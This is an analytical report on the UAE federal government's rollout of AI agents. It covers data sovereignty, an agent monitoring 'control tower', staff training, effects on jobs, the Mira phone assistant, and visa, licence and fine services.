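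Four of the six known partners are American, but they may not be typical of the other eleven, because reporters tend to name famous companies. Local and American companies also work together. In July Inception42, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi group G42 and specialises in agents under national control, announced a partnership with Microsoft to make their systems compatible, according to Aletihad's *توظيف وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي في 50% من العمليات الحكومية* (2026).

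### Dependence on American technology

The government calls FedAI "sovereign", a word that suppliers define in different ways. Open Innovation AI's *Building a Sovereign Agentic Workforce* defines it strictly, requiring everything from the chips and models to the monitoring tools to operate inside the country and under national control. The company sells such a system with du, a UAE telecoms operator, so it benefits from a definition that foreign cloud companies struggle to meet. The definition is still useful because it distinguishes where a computer is located from who controls it.

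Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities with a warrant can require a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the company keeps all the data in a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Encrypting the files with keys that only the UAE government holds protects them well in storage, but it helps less when an agent is working with them, because an AI model normally has to read the text unencrypted.

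The government could instead own and run the servers itself. It would gain control but have to hire scarce engineers and buy enough computers for the busiest day of the year. A sensible division would put ordinary work on a commercial cloud inside the UAE and keep identity records, health data and the logs on government servers. The 90 per cent target does not show which of these arrangements the government prefers, because "secure government infrastructure" could include a section of Microsoft's or Oracle's cloud reserved for ministries.

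The government can also choose between foreign and domestic models. The strongest models are American, and most of them are available only as a service, which the supplier can change or withdraw. The UAE has developed its own, including the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. A ministry that runs such a model on its own servers can keep the same version for years, so its tests remain valid. The model may make more mistakes on difficult cases, but simple tasks such as checking an insurance date do not require the strongest model. Entities could test a domestic model on each task and pay for a foreign one only where it makes noticeably fewer mistakes.

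Domestic models still need chips, and the best ones are American designs. Since 2023 the US has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to the UAE. It relaxed its curbs after the UAE's support in the conflict with Iran, according to a 2026 headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. This helps FedAI, but the US could tighten the curbs again if relations worsened. That would slow expansion, but chips already in the UAE would continue to work. By contrast, an agent that relies on a foreign company's model could stop the same day if the company had to withdraw it.

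The government has responded so far by combining local and foreign suppliers and writing new rules for buying AI. On 25 November the Cabinet added a section on AI procurement to the federal government's financial policies, but Gulf News does not describe its contents. The new rules most need to address lock-in, where changing supplier becomes so expensive that a customer stays even after prices rise. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East ran a headline about an IBM study that identified lock-in as the next risk for companies in the UAE. The warning is reasonable, but IBM has an interest in it because it is a FedAI partner and sells tools to businesses that use several suppliers.

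Good procurement rules would require a supplier to hand over the agent's instructions, test cases and logs in a format that a competitor can use, and to give notice before changing a model. An entity could check the handover clause once a year by using the material to run 1,000 old cases on a second supplier's model, then recording how many results change and how long the switch takes.

### The agent control tower

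The best source for the control tower is still Al Olama, who described it at a panel discussion in Dubai in October. According to Emarat Al Youm, he said that continuous audits of the tower's records would reduce the risk of agents straying from their set course. Sky News Arabia's *كيف تراقب الإمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026) reported that this was the first time the UAE had revealed the tower.

Al Olama described the tower as already existing. But there is no published document on who runs it, which agents must connect to it, how long it keeps records or what happens when it finds a problem. The Cabinet's announcement of FedAI six weeks later does not mention the tower, which could be part of the platform or a separate system.

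It is also unclear whether the tower can stop an agent. The Arabic name, *برج مراقبة*, is the usual term for an airport control tower, but *مراقبة* also means "monitoring". If an agent were wrongly cancelling permits, a system that only monitors might find 500 cancellations by the evening, while one that can intervene might suspend the agent after ten mistakes.

Having AI audit AI is sensible at this scale, but it still leaves plenty of work for people. Suppose agents make a million decisions and get 10,000 wrong. An AI auditor catches 80 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good decisions. Officials receive 27,800 flagged cases, of which 8,000 are real mistakes. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 2,300 hours. Because about seven in ten flags are false alarms, tired officials may start to dismiss them all.

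The auditor will also miss more if it uses the same AI model as the agent, because both may misunderstand a rule in the same way. A different model would help, as would fixed rules for simple checks. An agent's written explanation of a decision is not always the real cause of it, so the list of files the agent opened and changes it made is more reliable evidence.

In June experts were already warning that the UAE's rules for AI had to become working controls instead of policy documents, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026). The tower is the closest thing to such a control that the government has described. The government could test it by planting a few hundred wrong decisions in a copy of the system, then publish how many the tower caught and how long it took.

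## Training federal employees, and what happens to their jobs

Limits on databases and audits of logs depend on officials who can recognise a wrong decision. The government plans to train all 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, to work with agents. When the Cabinet approved the programme on 18 May, the prime minister called it the largest training programme in the government's history. By late November, officials had not said how many people had completed any part of it.

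### The programme and its partners

The programme divides employees into five categories, which The National described as leadership, technical skills, specialist roles, the general workforce and support for trainers. The only course whose contents are public is the one for trainers, the employees who will then teach their colleagues.

That course gives trainers 60 hours of teaching over three months, according to Al Bayan. They learn to work with AI, find uses for agents, and design, build and govern them, as well as how to teach and manage change. They also do practical projects in their own entities. FAHR, the federal human resources authority, runs the scheme and wants 1,000 trainers from 50 entities, all of them Emirati citizens, in four groups of 250. The first group held its opening workshop in early September and was due to finish in early December. Its 250 members are the closest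 figure to a count of employees trained, although in September they had only enrolled.

To reach all 80,000 employees, each of the 1,000 trainers would have to teach 79 others, or about four classes of 20. That is manageable, but the timing is harder. Even if each trainer runs the four courses back to back, the last will finish in September 2027, less than eight months before the April 2028 deadline. Some officials could be supervising agents for months before they are trained to do it.

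Abu Dhabi's own government has published figures showing that more than 95 per cent of its 30,000-plus employees have finished AI training, according to Bayoumi (2026), in *%95 نسبة إنجاز موظفي حكومة أبوظبي التدريب على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. A completion rate doesn't show what employees learned, but FAHR could easily publish one for federal employees.

In May the Cabinet promised partnerships with leading national universities. Officials have since named only one, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. It helps teach the trainers, along with Microsoft, the G42 companies Inception42 and Presight, the American Society for Human Resource Management, and Apolitical, which runs online courses for public servants.

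On 27 November the government announced training partnerships with nine technology companies. Ata lists them as Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, AI71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. They will provide training programmes, labs and specialist workshops, but the announcement does not specify the number of places or what each company will teach.

At least four of the nine are also partners in FedAI, the shared platform: e& (formerly Etisalat), Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle. Employees benefit from learning on the tools they will use at work, but a company that sells agents has little reason to teach them about cases where fixed rules would be cheaper and safer. FAHR or the university would be better suited to teach that part.

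The Cabinet also promised a digital learning platform suited to each employee's role and current ability. The platform did not exist in May, and six months later Al Bayan's *الإمارات تطلق شراكات استراتيجية لتدريب 80 ألف موظف في «الذكاء الاصطناعي»* (2026) still listed developing it among the programme's aims.

### What the incentives encourage

The prime minister said in April that he would assess ministers, directors general and whole entities during the two years. According to Dubai Media Office, the criteria are their ability to adopt the change, speed, understanding of the new technology and mastery of AI tools. The National's *UAE to launch new AI powered government model within two years* (2026) quotes his post on X, which added "quality of implementation". The government has not published how much each criterion counts. Speed is the easiest to measure, so it will probably count most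 unless somebody defines quality.

The pressure has advantages. Government projects often stall because one department delays a data-sharing agreement for six months, and a minister whose assessment depends on the project is likely to intervene.

The same pressure discourages directors from reporting failures. Suppose a director tests an agent on claims for disability benefits and finds that it wrongly refuses 6 per cent of them, while officials wrongly refuse 2 per cent. The director ought to report that the service is not yet suitable for conversion, but would then look slow next to a colleague who launched a similar agent without testing it properly. The director might instead use the agent to draft summaries, leave every decision to officials, and report the service as converted. This wouldn't harm claimants, but other ministries considering the same kind of agent wouldn't hear about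 the failed test.

The Cabinet could fix much of this by giving a director full credit for a documented decision not to convert a service. The service should still count in the national total, because otherwise ministries could raise their percentage by rejecting every difficult service.

Al Gergawi, the minister who manages the project, said in May that the government would link training directly to promotions, appointments and performance evaluations, according to Aletihad. In June he announced a "Top 3 AI Agents Award" at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs for agents with a measurable effect on the ministry's work. The Presidential Court has a similar award for its employees, according to Aletihad's *New government work model strategic directive to realise leadership’s vision* (2026).

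Awards like these are cheap and may bring out good ideas from junior staff, but they will probably favour time savings because they show up sooner than mistakes. A prize for finding the most serious fault in an agent would cost no more and would reduce that bias.

The link to promotion matters more than the prizes. A clerk who notices that an agent misreads insurance certificates has to tell a manager whose own appraisal may depend on that agent. FAHR could let staff report faults to someone outside their department, and count confirmed reports in their favour at the next promotion.

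### ADNOC's figures

Sultan Al Jaber, who runs the state oil company ADNOC and is also the industry minister, told officials at the May retreat that ADNOC had already trained 20,000 employees to build AI models for their own jobs. The employees had 3,000 of these models in active use. ADNOC was also using over 115 agents in corporate services such as personnel, finance, procurement and auditing, according to Dubai Media Office.

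These are the company's own figures, and the official account does not define an "active" model. Even if every model had a different builder, only 15 per cent of the trained employees would have one in use. That is a reasonable result, since most people don't need to build software to do their jobs well. But at the same rate, 80,000 federal employees would produce 12,000 small tools, and somebody would have to update each one when a rule changed or its builder left. Most federal employees would probably benefit more from learning to use and check agents than from learning to build them.

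Al Jaber's figures don't include hours saved, mistakes or any change in the number of employees. ADNOC is also an imperfect model for a ministry. If an agent at an oil company rejects a valid expense claim, the employee can complain and be paid the next week, but a worker whose permit a ministry wrongly cancels has far less power to get the mistake corrected.

### What officials have said about jobs

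Officials have announced no plan to cut jobs and have repeatedly said agents will help employees rather than replace them. Aletihad paraphrased Al Gergawi as saying at the retreat that AI "does not replace people but liberates them" and gives them more time for family, creativity and starting businesses. Ohood Al Roumi, the minister who chairs FAHR, said in June that employees and agents would work together as one team. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs wants its own agents to free employees for "higher-value work", which is the closest any of these statements comes to a redeployment policy.

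Officials have not promised that every employee will keep a job, and they have not said whether entities will go on filling vacancies. The April announcement also listed lower operating costs among the project's aims. Salaries are usually the largest cost in an office that mainly processes applications, so costs probably could not fall much if the number of employees stayed the same. The government could still save money by handling more work without hiring.

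Al Gergawi seems to prefer that version, in which the same employees produce more. He said that the trained workforce would have the productive capacity of 800,000 people, which would require each employee to do ten times as much. That figure is best read as a slogan. In the same speech he cited studies in which AI raised productivity by more than 40 per cent in some sectors, but a 40 per cent gain for every federal employee would give the workforce the capacity of only 112,000 people. Halving the time every task takes, which is roughly what the November strategy wants for operations, would raise that to 160,000.

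### Who works for the federal government

The training announcements do not break the 80,000 down by occupation or nationality. The first 250 trainers came from sectors including education, health, security and justice, foreign affairs, energy and the environment, which gives a rough idea of the mix. Many federal employees are therefore probably teachers, nurses and others who spend most of their day away from a desk. An agent might do some of their paperwork, such as a nurse's shift report, but it can't do physical tasks such as changing a dressing.

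Emirati citizens make up only about a tenth of the population, and most of those with jobs have traditionally worked for the federal government or the government of an emirate. Government jobs have usually offered them better pay, shorter hours and more security than private companies do, and are one of the main ways the country shares its oil wealth with its citizens.

Since 2022 the government has required private companies with 50 or more employees to raise the share of Emiratis in their skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, and it tops up the salaries of citizens who take such jobs. If ministries dismissed thousands of citizens, those people would compete for these jobs with the graduates the policy is meant to help.

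The government therefore seems unlikely to dismiss citizens openly. Ministries could more easily leave vacancies empty or decline to renew the contracts of foreign employees, who often need a job to stay in the country. If 5 per cent of federal employees retired or left each year and the government hired nobody, it would have 4,000 fewer employees after one year and about 7,800 fewer after two. Nobody would be dismissed, but young Emiratis expecting to join a ministry in 2027 would find far fewer openings.

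Al Gergawi's remark about starting businesses suggests another route for employees. Since 2023, Emirati federal employees have been able to take a year off on half pay to set up a company and then return to their jobs. Agents could make it easier for a ministry to spare employees for that year.

### If half the work takes half the time

If agents take on the work that fills half of federal employees' hours, and that work then takes half as long, they free a quarter of employees' time. For 80,000 employees, that equals 20,000 full-time posts, or 36 million hours a year at 1,800 hours per post.

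This is an illustration and probably much too high as a forecast. It assumes that half of services and operations account for half of the hours, which won't be true if ministries start with services that few people use. It also assumes that agents could share the work of every employee, including teachers and nurses, and that the amount of work stays the same. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time and then together, using guesses for the alternative values.

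| Assumption | Full-time posts' worth of hours freed |
|---|---|
| Half of all hours, and the work takes half as long | 20,000 |
| Agents save a quarter of the time instead of half | 10,000 |
| The converted work makes up 20 per cent of hours instead of half | 8,000 |
| Agents can share the work of only 50,000 employees | 12,500 |
| All three changes together | 2,500 |

Some of the best evidence on how much time AI saves in government offices comes from Britain. In the UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 civil servants who used an AI assistant for three months in late 2024 reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6 per cent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The same saving across the UAE's 80,000 federal employees would equal the working time of about 4,600 people.

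But people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The UK Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of 1,000 Copilot licences and found that the assistant helped with emails and summaries but made data analysis in spreadsheets slower and less accurate. The department found no solid evidence that the time savings had raised productivity.

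The tools in all three studies are now about two years old, and agents in 2026 can do far more. But the gap between reported and measured savings is still a good reason to time the work before and after introducing an agent, instead of relying on a survey.

Ministries could use the hours freed by agents to employ fewer people, serve the public better or check the agents' work. If a post costs Dh250,000 a year, cutting 20,000 posts would save Dh5 billion a year, before subtracting the cost of the agents. If the employees stayed, they could spend longer on hardship requests and complaints, where talking to a person often helps. Quicker services might attract more applications, which would take up some of the freed hours.

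Checking the agents' work could take up much of the time they save. If agents handled half of the 308 million digital transactions a year and an official spent three minutes checking each one, the checks would take 7.7 million hours. That is about a fifth of the 36 million hours saved in the first row of the table, but in the last row, where agents save only 4.5 million hours, checking everything would take longer than the agents saved. This is another reason to concentrate checks on doubtful and harmful decisions.

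While the agents are new, ministries should probably put better checking ahead of cutting posts. They can cut a post later if the agent proves reliable, but they can't easily get back an experienced official who has retired.

### Loss of skill and over-reliance

Routine work gives officials practice, a benefit rarely mentioned in official statements about freeing people from it. An official who has decided thousands of renewals can recognize an unusual one. If an AI agent prepares every case, officials may gradually lose that ability at the same time as catching the agent's mistakes becomes their main job.

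Some of the clearest evidence on whether people lose skills when they use AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It compares examinations that doctors did without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed. Still, a drop that large within months is worrying, especially because all 19 doctors were very experienced.

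New employees may never acquire the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of software tools and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant did not make them significantly faster either. Participants who asked it to explain things learned more than those who just had it write the code, so how a ministry teaches recruits to use an agent could matter a good deal.

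Over-reliance can also affect people who have kept their skills. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who each worked through six cases and could consult advice from an AI model. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who saw correct advice.

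All 44 doctors had already completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. This raises doubts about a programme that relies on training to make human review work. The trial was small, and diagnosing a patient is harder than checking a permit. But the bad advice appeared in half of the cases, which gave the doctors many chances to become suspicious. An official whose agent is right 99 times out of 100 has much less reason to look closely at the next file.

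FAHR could run a similar test on federal employees. Before and after the course, it could give 500 officials a hundred old cases each, with an agent's recommendations, ten of them deliberately wrong. If officials caught nine of the ten errors both times, the course would have added little, but human review would be working. If they caught three both times, a ministry should not count their approval as much of a safeguard, whatever the law requires of the official who gives it.

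To maintain officials' skills, ministries could have them decide one case in twenty without seeing the agent's answer. This would take a small part of the time saved and also show how often officials and the agent disagree. Recruits could spend their first few months deciding cases by hand, with an experienced colleague checking them, before they start approving the agent's work.

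## What changes for residents: visas, licences and fines

Residents will notice little before March 2027, because the first four federal agents are all for government staff. That month, the government plans to launch Mira, an AI phone assistant that should complete requests as well as answer questions. It wants Mira to cover every federal service by the end of 2027. The rules behind those services will probably stay much the same, since the announcements about Mira do not mention changes to visa fees, licence conditions or traffic fines.

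### The first services

The Cabinet approved the phase-one list on 18 May, with categories for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It did not publish the individual services. Officials chose them by transaction volume, importance to individuals and investors, and unspecified "technical and regulatory criteria", according to Sharjah24's *Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE national Agentic AI programme* (2026). The Cabinet had approved only a list, and entities had yet to develop the services on it, although Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first AI government service bundles* called the approval the programme's "first tangible delivery".

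The fullest public list of named services came in December, when *UAE residents can now test the future of government services* (Ata, 2026) listed those the public could try at Mira Lab, a stand at the GITEX technology fair in Dubai. The government has not said whether these are the services it approved in May, so their placement in the table's May categories is an inference.

| Category approved in May | Services shown in December that probably belong to it |
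|---|---|
| Citizens | Passport renewal, inflation allowance, registration of insured people |
| Residents | Residence permit renewal, issue and renewal of employment contracts |
| Businesses | 13 services for industrial investors, licensing of chartered accountants, renewal of healthcare professionals' licences |
| General public | Emirates ID renewal, traffic fine payment, medical appointments, university registration, attestation of certificates and other documents, cards for people with disabilities, private boat licences, permits to import protected animals and plants |

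Most of these are sensible places to start, but the inflation allowance needs more caution. It helps citizens on low incomes pay for food, fuel and electricity, so a family that Mira wrongly rejected could struggle to afford them for months.

### How Mira should work

The prime minister described Mira as one interface for all government services, available at any hour on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor. Al Bayan quotes his five examples: a parent asks how a child is doing at a government school, a patient tracks appointments and talks to a doctor, an investor renews contracts, a pensioner asks about a pension, and a citizen renews a passport or identity card. Mira would have to act as an agent to handle the two renewals, but only needs to look up information for the parent and the pensioner.

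A renewal would begin with the user explaining what they need. According to Saseendran, Mira would then identify the right service, collect the information that government entities already hold and prepare the documents. Al Bayan's fuller account says the next steps include reviewing the data, confirming the request and completing the transaction, but the Arabic sentence doesn't specify whether the user or Mira confirms. The user should, at least for anything that costs money or ends a legal status.

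Officials promise that people will be able to use their own language, which could mean everyday words instead of official terms, as in the prime minister's Arabic statement, or a choice of languages, as Saseendran reports. Both would help, because most residents are foreigners and many speak Hindi, Urdu, Malayalam, Bengali or Tagalog better than Arabic or English. But the government has not published a list of languages or said whether Mira will accept both speech and text in each. AI models also tend to make more mistakes in languages with less training data, so the government should publish the share of requests Mira completes in each language.

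The announcements do not include details of how people will sign in. UAE Pass is the obvious choice, because a user's identity must be verified before Mira can show a pension or renew a passport. Visitors may need another method, since they have no Emirates ID. Using a single assistant also makes a stolen sign-in more dangerous. Today, somebody who tricks a resident into approving a login might reach one ministry's app, but through Mira they might reach medical appointments, identity documents and employment contracts.

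Mira will open in phases. The services due in March should include residency, identity documents, passport renewal, education and healthcare. Gulf News reported that on 25 November the Cabinet told all federal entities to connect their services by deadlines it has not published, and ordered that executive teams be formed to speed up the work. Emirates 24|7's *UAE’s AI-powered government assistant ‘Mira’* (2026) reported that the government held a workshop in Dubai five days later to prepare the entities.

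The end of 2027 is an ambitious date. Federal entities had 1,633 digital services in September 2026. If 100 of them open in March, entities will have to connect about 1,530 more in the following nine months, or 170 a month. They could manage that if connecting a service just means Mira fills in the existing web form. Redesigning each service and testing it properly would take much longer.

If every federal service is available through Mira by December 2027, the government could report that agents support 100 per cent of its services, four months before the April 2028 deadline. It could do so even if officials still handle each case as they did before. Anyone checking whether the target has been met will need to know what happens to a request after Mira submits it.

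### The trial at Mira Lab

Mira Lab opened on 8 December with services from 27 federal entities, roughly half of the 50 that took part in the June workshop. Visitors can use Mira and comment on how accessible, efficient and easy the services are. Mohamed bin Taliah, who heads the project's services track, said the comments would help entities find weaknesses before the launch, according to Ata.

This works well for finding confusing questions and missing buttons but poorly for finding wrong decisions, because visitors cannot tell whether Mira applied the right rule. It is also unclear whether visitors complete real transactions or use invented records. Clean, invented records would leave out the expired passports and misspelt names that cause trouble in practice.

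People who go to a technology fair are probably more comfortable with AI than the average resident. The government could get more useful results by taking Mira to workers' accommodation and clinics. It could give 200 people a situation with a known right answer, such as a lost passport two weeks before a visa expires, and count how many reach the right service. It would have to do this soon, because the launch is about three months after the fair.

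### Whether Mira will be the only way in

The government has not announced plans to close its websites, apps or service counters. But officials describe Mira as a "single point of access" that removes the need to use several platforms and channels. Mira could operate alongside the existing channels or eventually replace them. Ministries will have a reason to close the others, because running a counter and an assistant costs more than running the assistant alone.

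Some people will need the counters for years. An older citizen may not own a smartphone, a worker may not be able to read the confirmation message, and some residents will not want an AI model to handle their medical or family records. Speech could make Mira easier to use than a web form for people who are blind or cannot read, but it does little to help people who are deaf or whose dialect the software does not recognise.

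Many people now pay typing centres, which are private shops, to fill in government forms for them. A clerk there often knows which photograph the system will reject and which office to call. These shops will lose customers if Mira works well, but if it works badly, people will hand their phones to the clerks, who would then have access to everything Mira can reach. The government could prevent this by letting residents authorise a helper for one transaction only.

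The federal design guide for agents calls for human support when needed, according to the UAE Government portal. In an interview with Al Bayan, Ali bin Sebaa Al Marri, who heads the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, listed contact with staff, privacy, accuracy and human oversight among the conditions for Mira's success. Neither source specifies how quickly a person must answer or whether the user can ask for one at the start, so a ministry could offer human support that takes five days to reach and still satisfy the guide's wording.

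### Who is responsible for visas, licences and fines

Many everyday tasks involve both levels of government, and only the federal part counts towards the 50 per cent target. The division below is simplified.

| Task | Federal part | Emirate part | Shown at Mira Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a residence visa | Immigration law, work permits, and residence permits outside Dubai | Dubai's own directorate handles residence permits there | Renewal of residence permits and employment contracts |
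| Renewing a business licence | Some industrial services, tax registration | Most trade licences, including those from free zones | Services for industrial investors, but no ordinary trade licences |
| Renewing a professional licence | Chartered accountants, and some healthcare workers | Healthcare workers in Abu Dhabi and Dubai | Both of the federal licences |
| Paying or disputing a traffic fine | Traffic law and a national payment system | Local police, road tolls and parking | Payment only |

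### Renewing a residence visa

An accountant at a private company in Sharjah usually renews her visa every two years. Her employer sponsors it, so the company does most of the work:

1. The company renews her work permit and contract with the labour ministry.
2. She goes to a clinic for a blood test and a chest X-ray.
3. The company renews her health insurance.
4. The company applies to the Federal Authority for Identity, Citizenship, Customs and Port Security (ICP) for a new residence permit and Emirates ID, and submits her passport, photograph, medical result and proof of insurance.
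5. ICP checks for unpaid fines and security concerns, then issues the permit and the card.

The order can vary, and the government has already combined many of these steps for employers on a platform called the Work Bundle.

Most visa processing leaves little room for judgement, such as checking whether a passport has expired. Judgement is needed when an X-ray is unclear, a security check raises a concern, or somebody asks the authority to waive fines for overstaying a visa. An agent could collect the papers in these cases, but an official should decide them, because a person who is refused can lose their job and their home in the country.

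The government has announced that residence services will be among the first on Mira, and visitors to Mira Lab can try renewing a residence permit and an employment contract. This suggests that Mira will fetch the passport details and the contract, so the company will have less to upload. Mira might also book the medical test and warn the accountant two months before her visa expires, though officials have not promised either. She will still have to go to the clinic, and if the test causes most of the wait, a faster application will not help her much.

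It is less clear who would make the request. Officials present Mira as a personal assistant, but an employee cannot normally renew a visa that her employer sponsors. The company's administrator may have 200 renewals to manage and would need a way to handle them all through Mira. The accountant could still benefit if Mira showed her each step as the company completed it. Some workers now learn only after daily fines have begun that their employer has let their visa lapse.

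In Dubai, home to about a third of the country's population, the local directorate processes residence permits. Mira Lab includes only federal entities, and officials have not said whether Dubai residents can renew a permit through Mira in March. Al Marri described closer links between federal and local services as an opportunity, which suggests that some of those links do not exist yet.

### Renewing a business or professional licence

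A restaurant owner in Dubai renews her trade licence with the emirate's Department of Economy and Tourism. She needs a registered lease and the licence number, must settle any outstanding fines, and may need new approvals from other regulators. If nothing has changed, she can often pay online and receive the licence quickly. Decisions require judgement when the restaurant adds a new activity, such as shisha, or when a food safety inspector finds a problem.

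The Agentic AI Project does not cover this renewal, and Mira may never handle it. The owner could easily think otherwise, because the prime minister referred to "all government services". She would deal with federal bodies for her cooks' work permits and VAT. Even after Mira covers every federal service, the owner may need Mira for those and a Dubai app for the restaurant itself.

One expert told Aletihad (2026) that starting a business could automatically trigger licensing, compliance checks, bank paperwork, visa steps and renewal reminders through one interface. This was a prediction, not a government plan. Such a system would need the emirates, the free zones and private banks to connect their systems, but the Cabinet's November order applies only to federal entities.

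Professional licences are a better test of the federal programme. A nurse in Ajman has traditionally renewed her licence with the federal health ministry, while nurses in Abu Dhabi and Dubai have gone to their emirate's health authority. The federal ministry checks that her current licence is in order, that she has done enough professional training and that no serious complaint stands against her. An agent could count the hours of training, but someone who knows nursing should decide whether an unusual overseas course counts or how much weight a complaint deserves.

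Mira Lab includes the renewal of healthcare professionals' licences but does not specify which checks an agent makes. A cautious version would approve straightforward renewals at once and pass the rest to staff. Speed matters because a nurse whose licence lapses cannot work, but a mistaken renewal could put patients at risk.

Factory owners may see the largest change. The industry ministry's merger of 15 services cuts some transactions to five minutes and saves about 14,600 working hours a year, according to Al Bayan. That equals the work of about eight full-time employees. Other accounts say the ministry's package covers 13 or 19 services, so the figures may refer to different versions. Merging forms can save a lot of time without any AI, and the ministry has not said how much of the saving, if any, comes from an AI agent.

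### Paying and disputing a traffic fine

A federal law sets the main traffic offences and penalties, but local police usually issue the fine. When a speed camera in Dubai photographs a car, the police match the number plate to its registered owner and send them a message with the amount. The owner can pay through the police or through the Interior Ministry's national system, and cannot renew the car's registration until they pay any outstanding fines. The individual emirates handle road tolls and parking charges.

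To dispute the fine, the driver normally goes to the force that issued it with the fine number and evidence, such as a sale contract showing that the car had a new owner. An officer reviews the case, and the dispute can go on to prosecutors and a court. Disputes involve most of the discretion because, although a camera can measure a car's speed, a person has to decide whether the driver had a good reason to cross a red line, such as making way for an ambulance.

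The government has announced only that people will be able to pay fines through Mira. Nothing published so far covers disputing a fine, and Mira may not be able to retrieve a camera photograph from a local police force. Judging by its general purpose, it might direct a driver to the right office.

If paying a fine takes ten seconds and disputing it takes an afternoon, more people will pay fines they do not owe. Suppose police issue a million fines and 1 per cent are wrong. If easier payment cuts the share of those 10,000 drivers who object from 20 to 10 per cent, another 1,000 will pay. The government would also receive fewer complaints, which might look like better policing. Mira should show the photograph and an objection button beside the payment button.

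A fine paid through Mira could count towards the federal target even if Dubai's police issued it, because the Interior Ministry runs the national payment system. The ministry could then report millions of agentic transactions without any change in the decisions that matter to drivers.

### How failure would look to a user

Suppose a man sells his car, but the official record is never updated with the new owner's name. He receives three speeding fines for the car he sold, and Mira tells him that he cannot renew the registration of his next one. He calls two offices, and both confirm the mistake because they use the same incorrect record. To him, the offices seem to agree with each other and ignore his sale contract. Mira would need to show him which record it used and which entity can correct that record.

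A misunderstood request may be harder to spot. A worker who is changing jobs might say in Urdu that he has finished with his company and needs his visa sorted out. Mira could take this as a request to cancel the visa or to move it to a new employer. Cancellation can set a deadline for him to leave the country. The confirmation message should state in Urdu that he is about to end his right to stay, and give the date by which he would have to leave. A message in English that reads "Proceed with visa service?" would not protect him. The government could look for such errors by counting how often people reverse a request within a day or repeat it in different words.

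Residents would see unwanted payments on their bank statements. Officials have not said that Mira will pay without asking, but Al Gergawi wants services that anticipate what people need, and AutoGov already pays for renewals in Abu Dhabi. A boat owner might agree to automatic renewals in 2027, decide to sell the boat in 2028, and find that Mira renewed the boat's licence a week before the sale. The owner's earlier consent would not meaningfully cover that payment. A notice a few days before each payment, with a way to cancel, would prevent most of these cases, and refunds for the rest should be as quick as the charges.

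For many users, the worst message would be a refusal without a reason. If Mira tells a low-income citizen only that it "could not complete" her application for the inflation allowance, she cannot tell whether her income is too high and she should give up, a salary record is out of date and needs correcting, or the system is down and she should try again tomorrow. A useful refusal would include the rule and the record behind it, and the official who can review the case.

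## The separate programmes of Abu Dhabi and Dubai

Mira will cover federal services, but most of the country's residents live in Abu Dhabi or Dubai, where the emirate's government runs many of the services people use most. Both emirates have their own budgets, suppliers and plans for AI. If the federal project succeeded and Dubai's failed, a Dubai restaurant owner would get work permits for her cooks faster but wait just as long as before for a new trade licence.

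In March 2025 Abu Dhabi signed an agreement with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company, for a government cloud that can process more than 11 million digital interactions a day, according to the Department of Government Enablement (2026). By comparison, federal entities complete about 840,000 digital transactions a day. The figures are only roughly comparable, because 11 million is the cloud's capacity, not its actual use, and an "interaction" may be as small as opening a page.

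### Abu Dhabi's goal of an "AI-native" government

Abu Dhabi wants to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. The announcements do not define the term, but it suggests services designed around AI from the start. The digital strategy behind the goal, which covers 2025 to 2027, sets a clearer target of digitising and automating every government process. Fixed rules also count as automation, so Abu Dhabi could reach this target with few agents, and it is not necessarily more ambitious than the federal target of 50 per cent.

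Abu Dhabi's strategy has a budget of Dh13 billion ($3.5 billion), according to *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026). This pays for digital services in general, and the share for agents is not public. The National (2025) reported that the strategy is forecast to add more than Dh24 billion to the emirate's economy by 2027 and create over 5,000 jobs. These forecasts will be hard to check even afterwards.

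Most of the published figures on progress are counts. In early 2026 Abu Dhabi had identified over 200 uses for AI and had more than 100 of them in operation, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s DGE Partners With Inception*. Like the federal count of 140 assistants, this number is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

Abu Dhabi seems to have got its departments to cooperate, which many governments struggle to do. Ruba Al Hassan, a senior official in the Department of Government Enablement, told Rashid that foreign delegations often ask how the emirate did it. She said the departments now agree on a shared goal before they start talks. Rashid credits years of joining up services, backed by money and the power to make departments take part. The federal Cabinet has similar power over ministries, but not over the emirates.

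By August 2025 Malaffi, Abu Dhabi's health information exchange, held 3.5 billion clinical records from over 3,000 facilities. AI uses such records to warn doctors about risks like diabetes and kidney disease. Facilities can share records through Malaffi without a patient's written consent, and Rashid found it unclear whether patients can refuse the AI analysis while still letting their doctors see the records.

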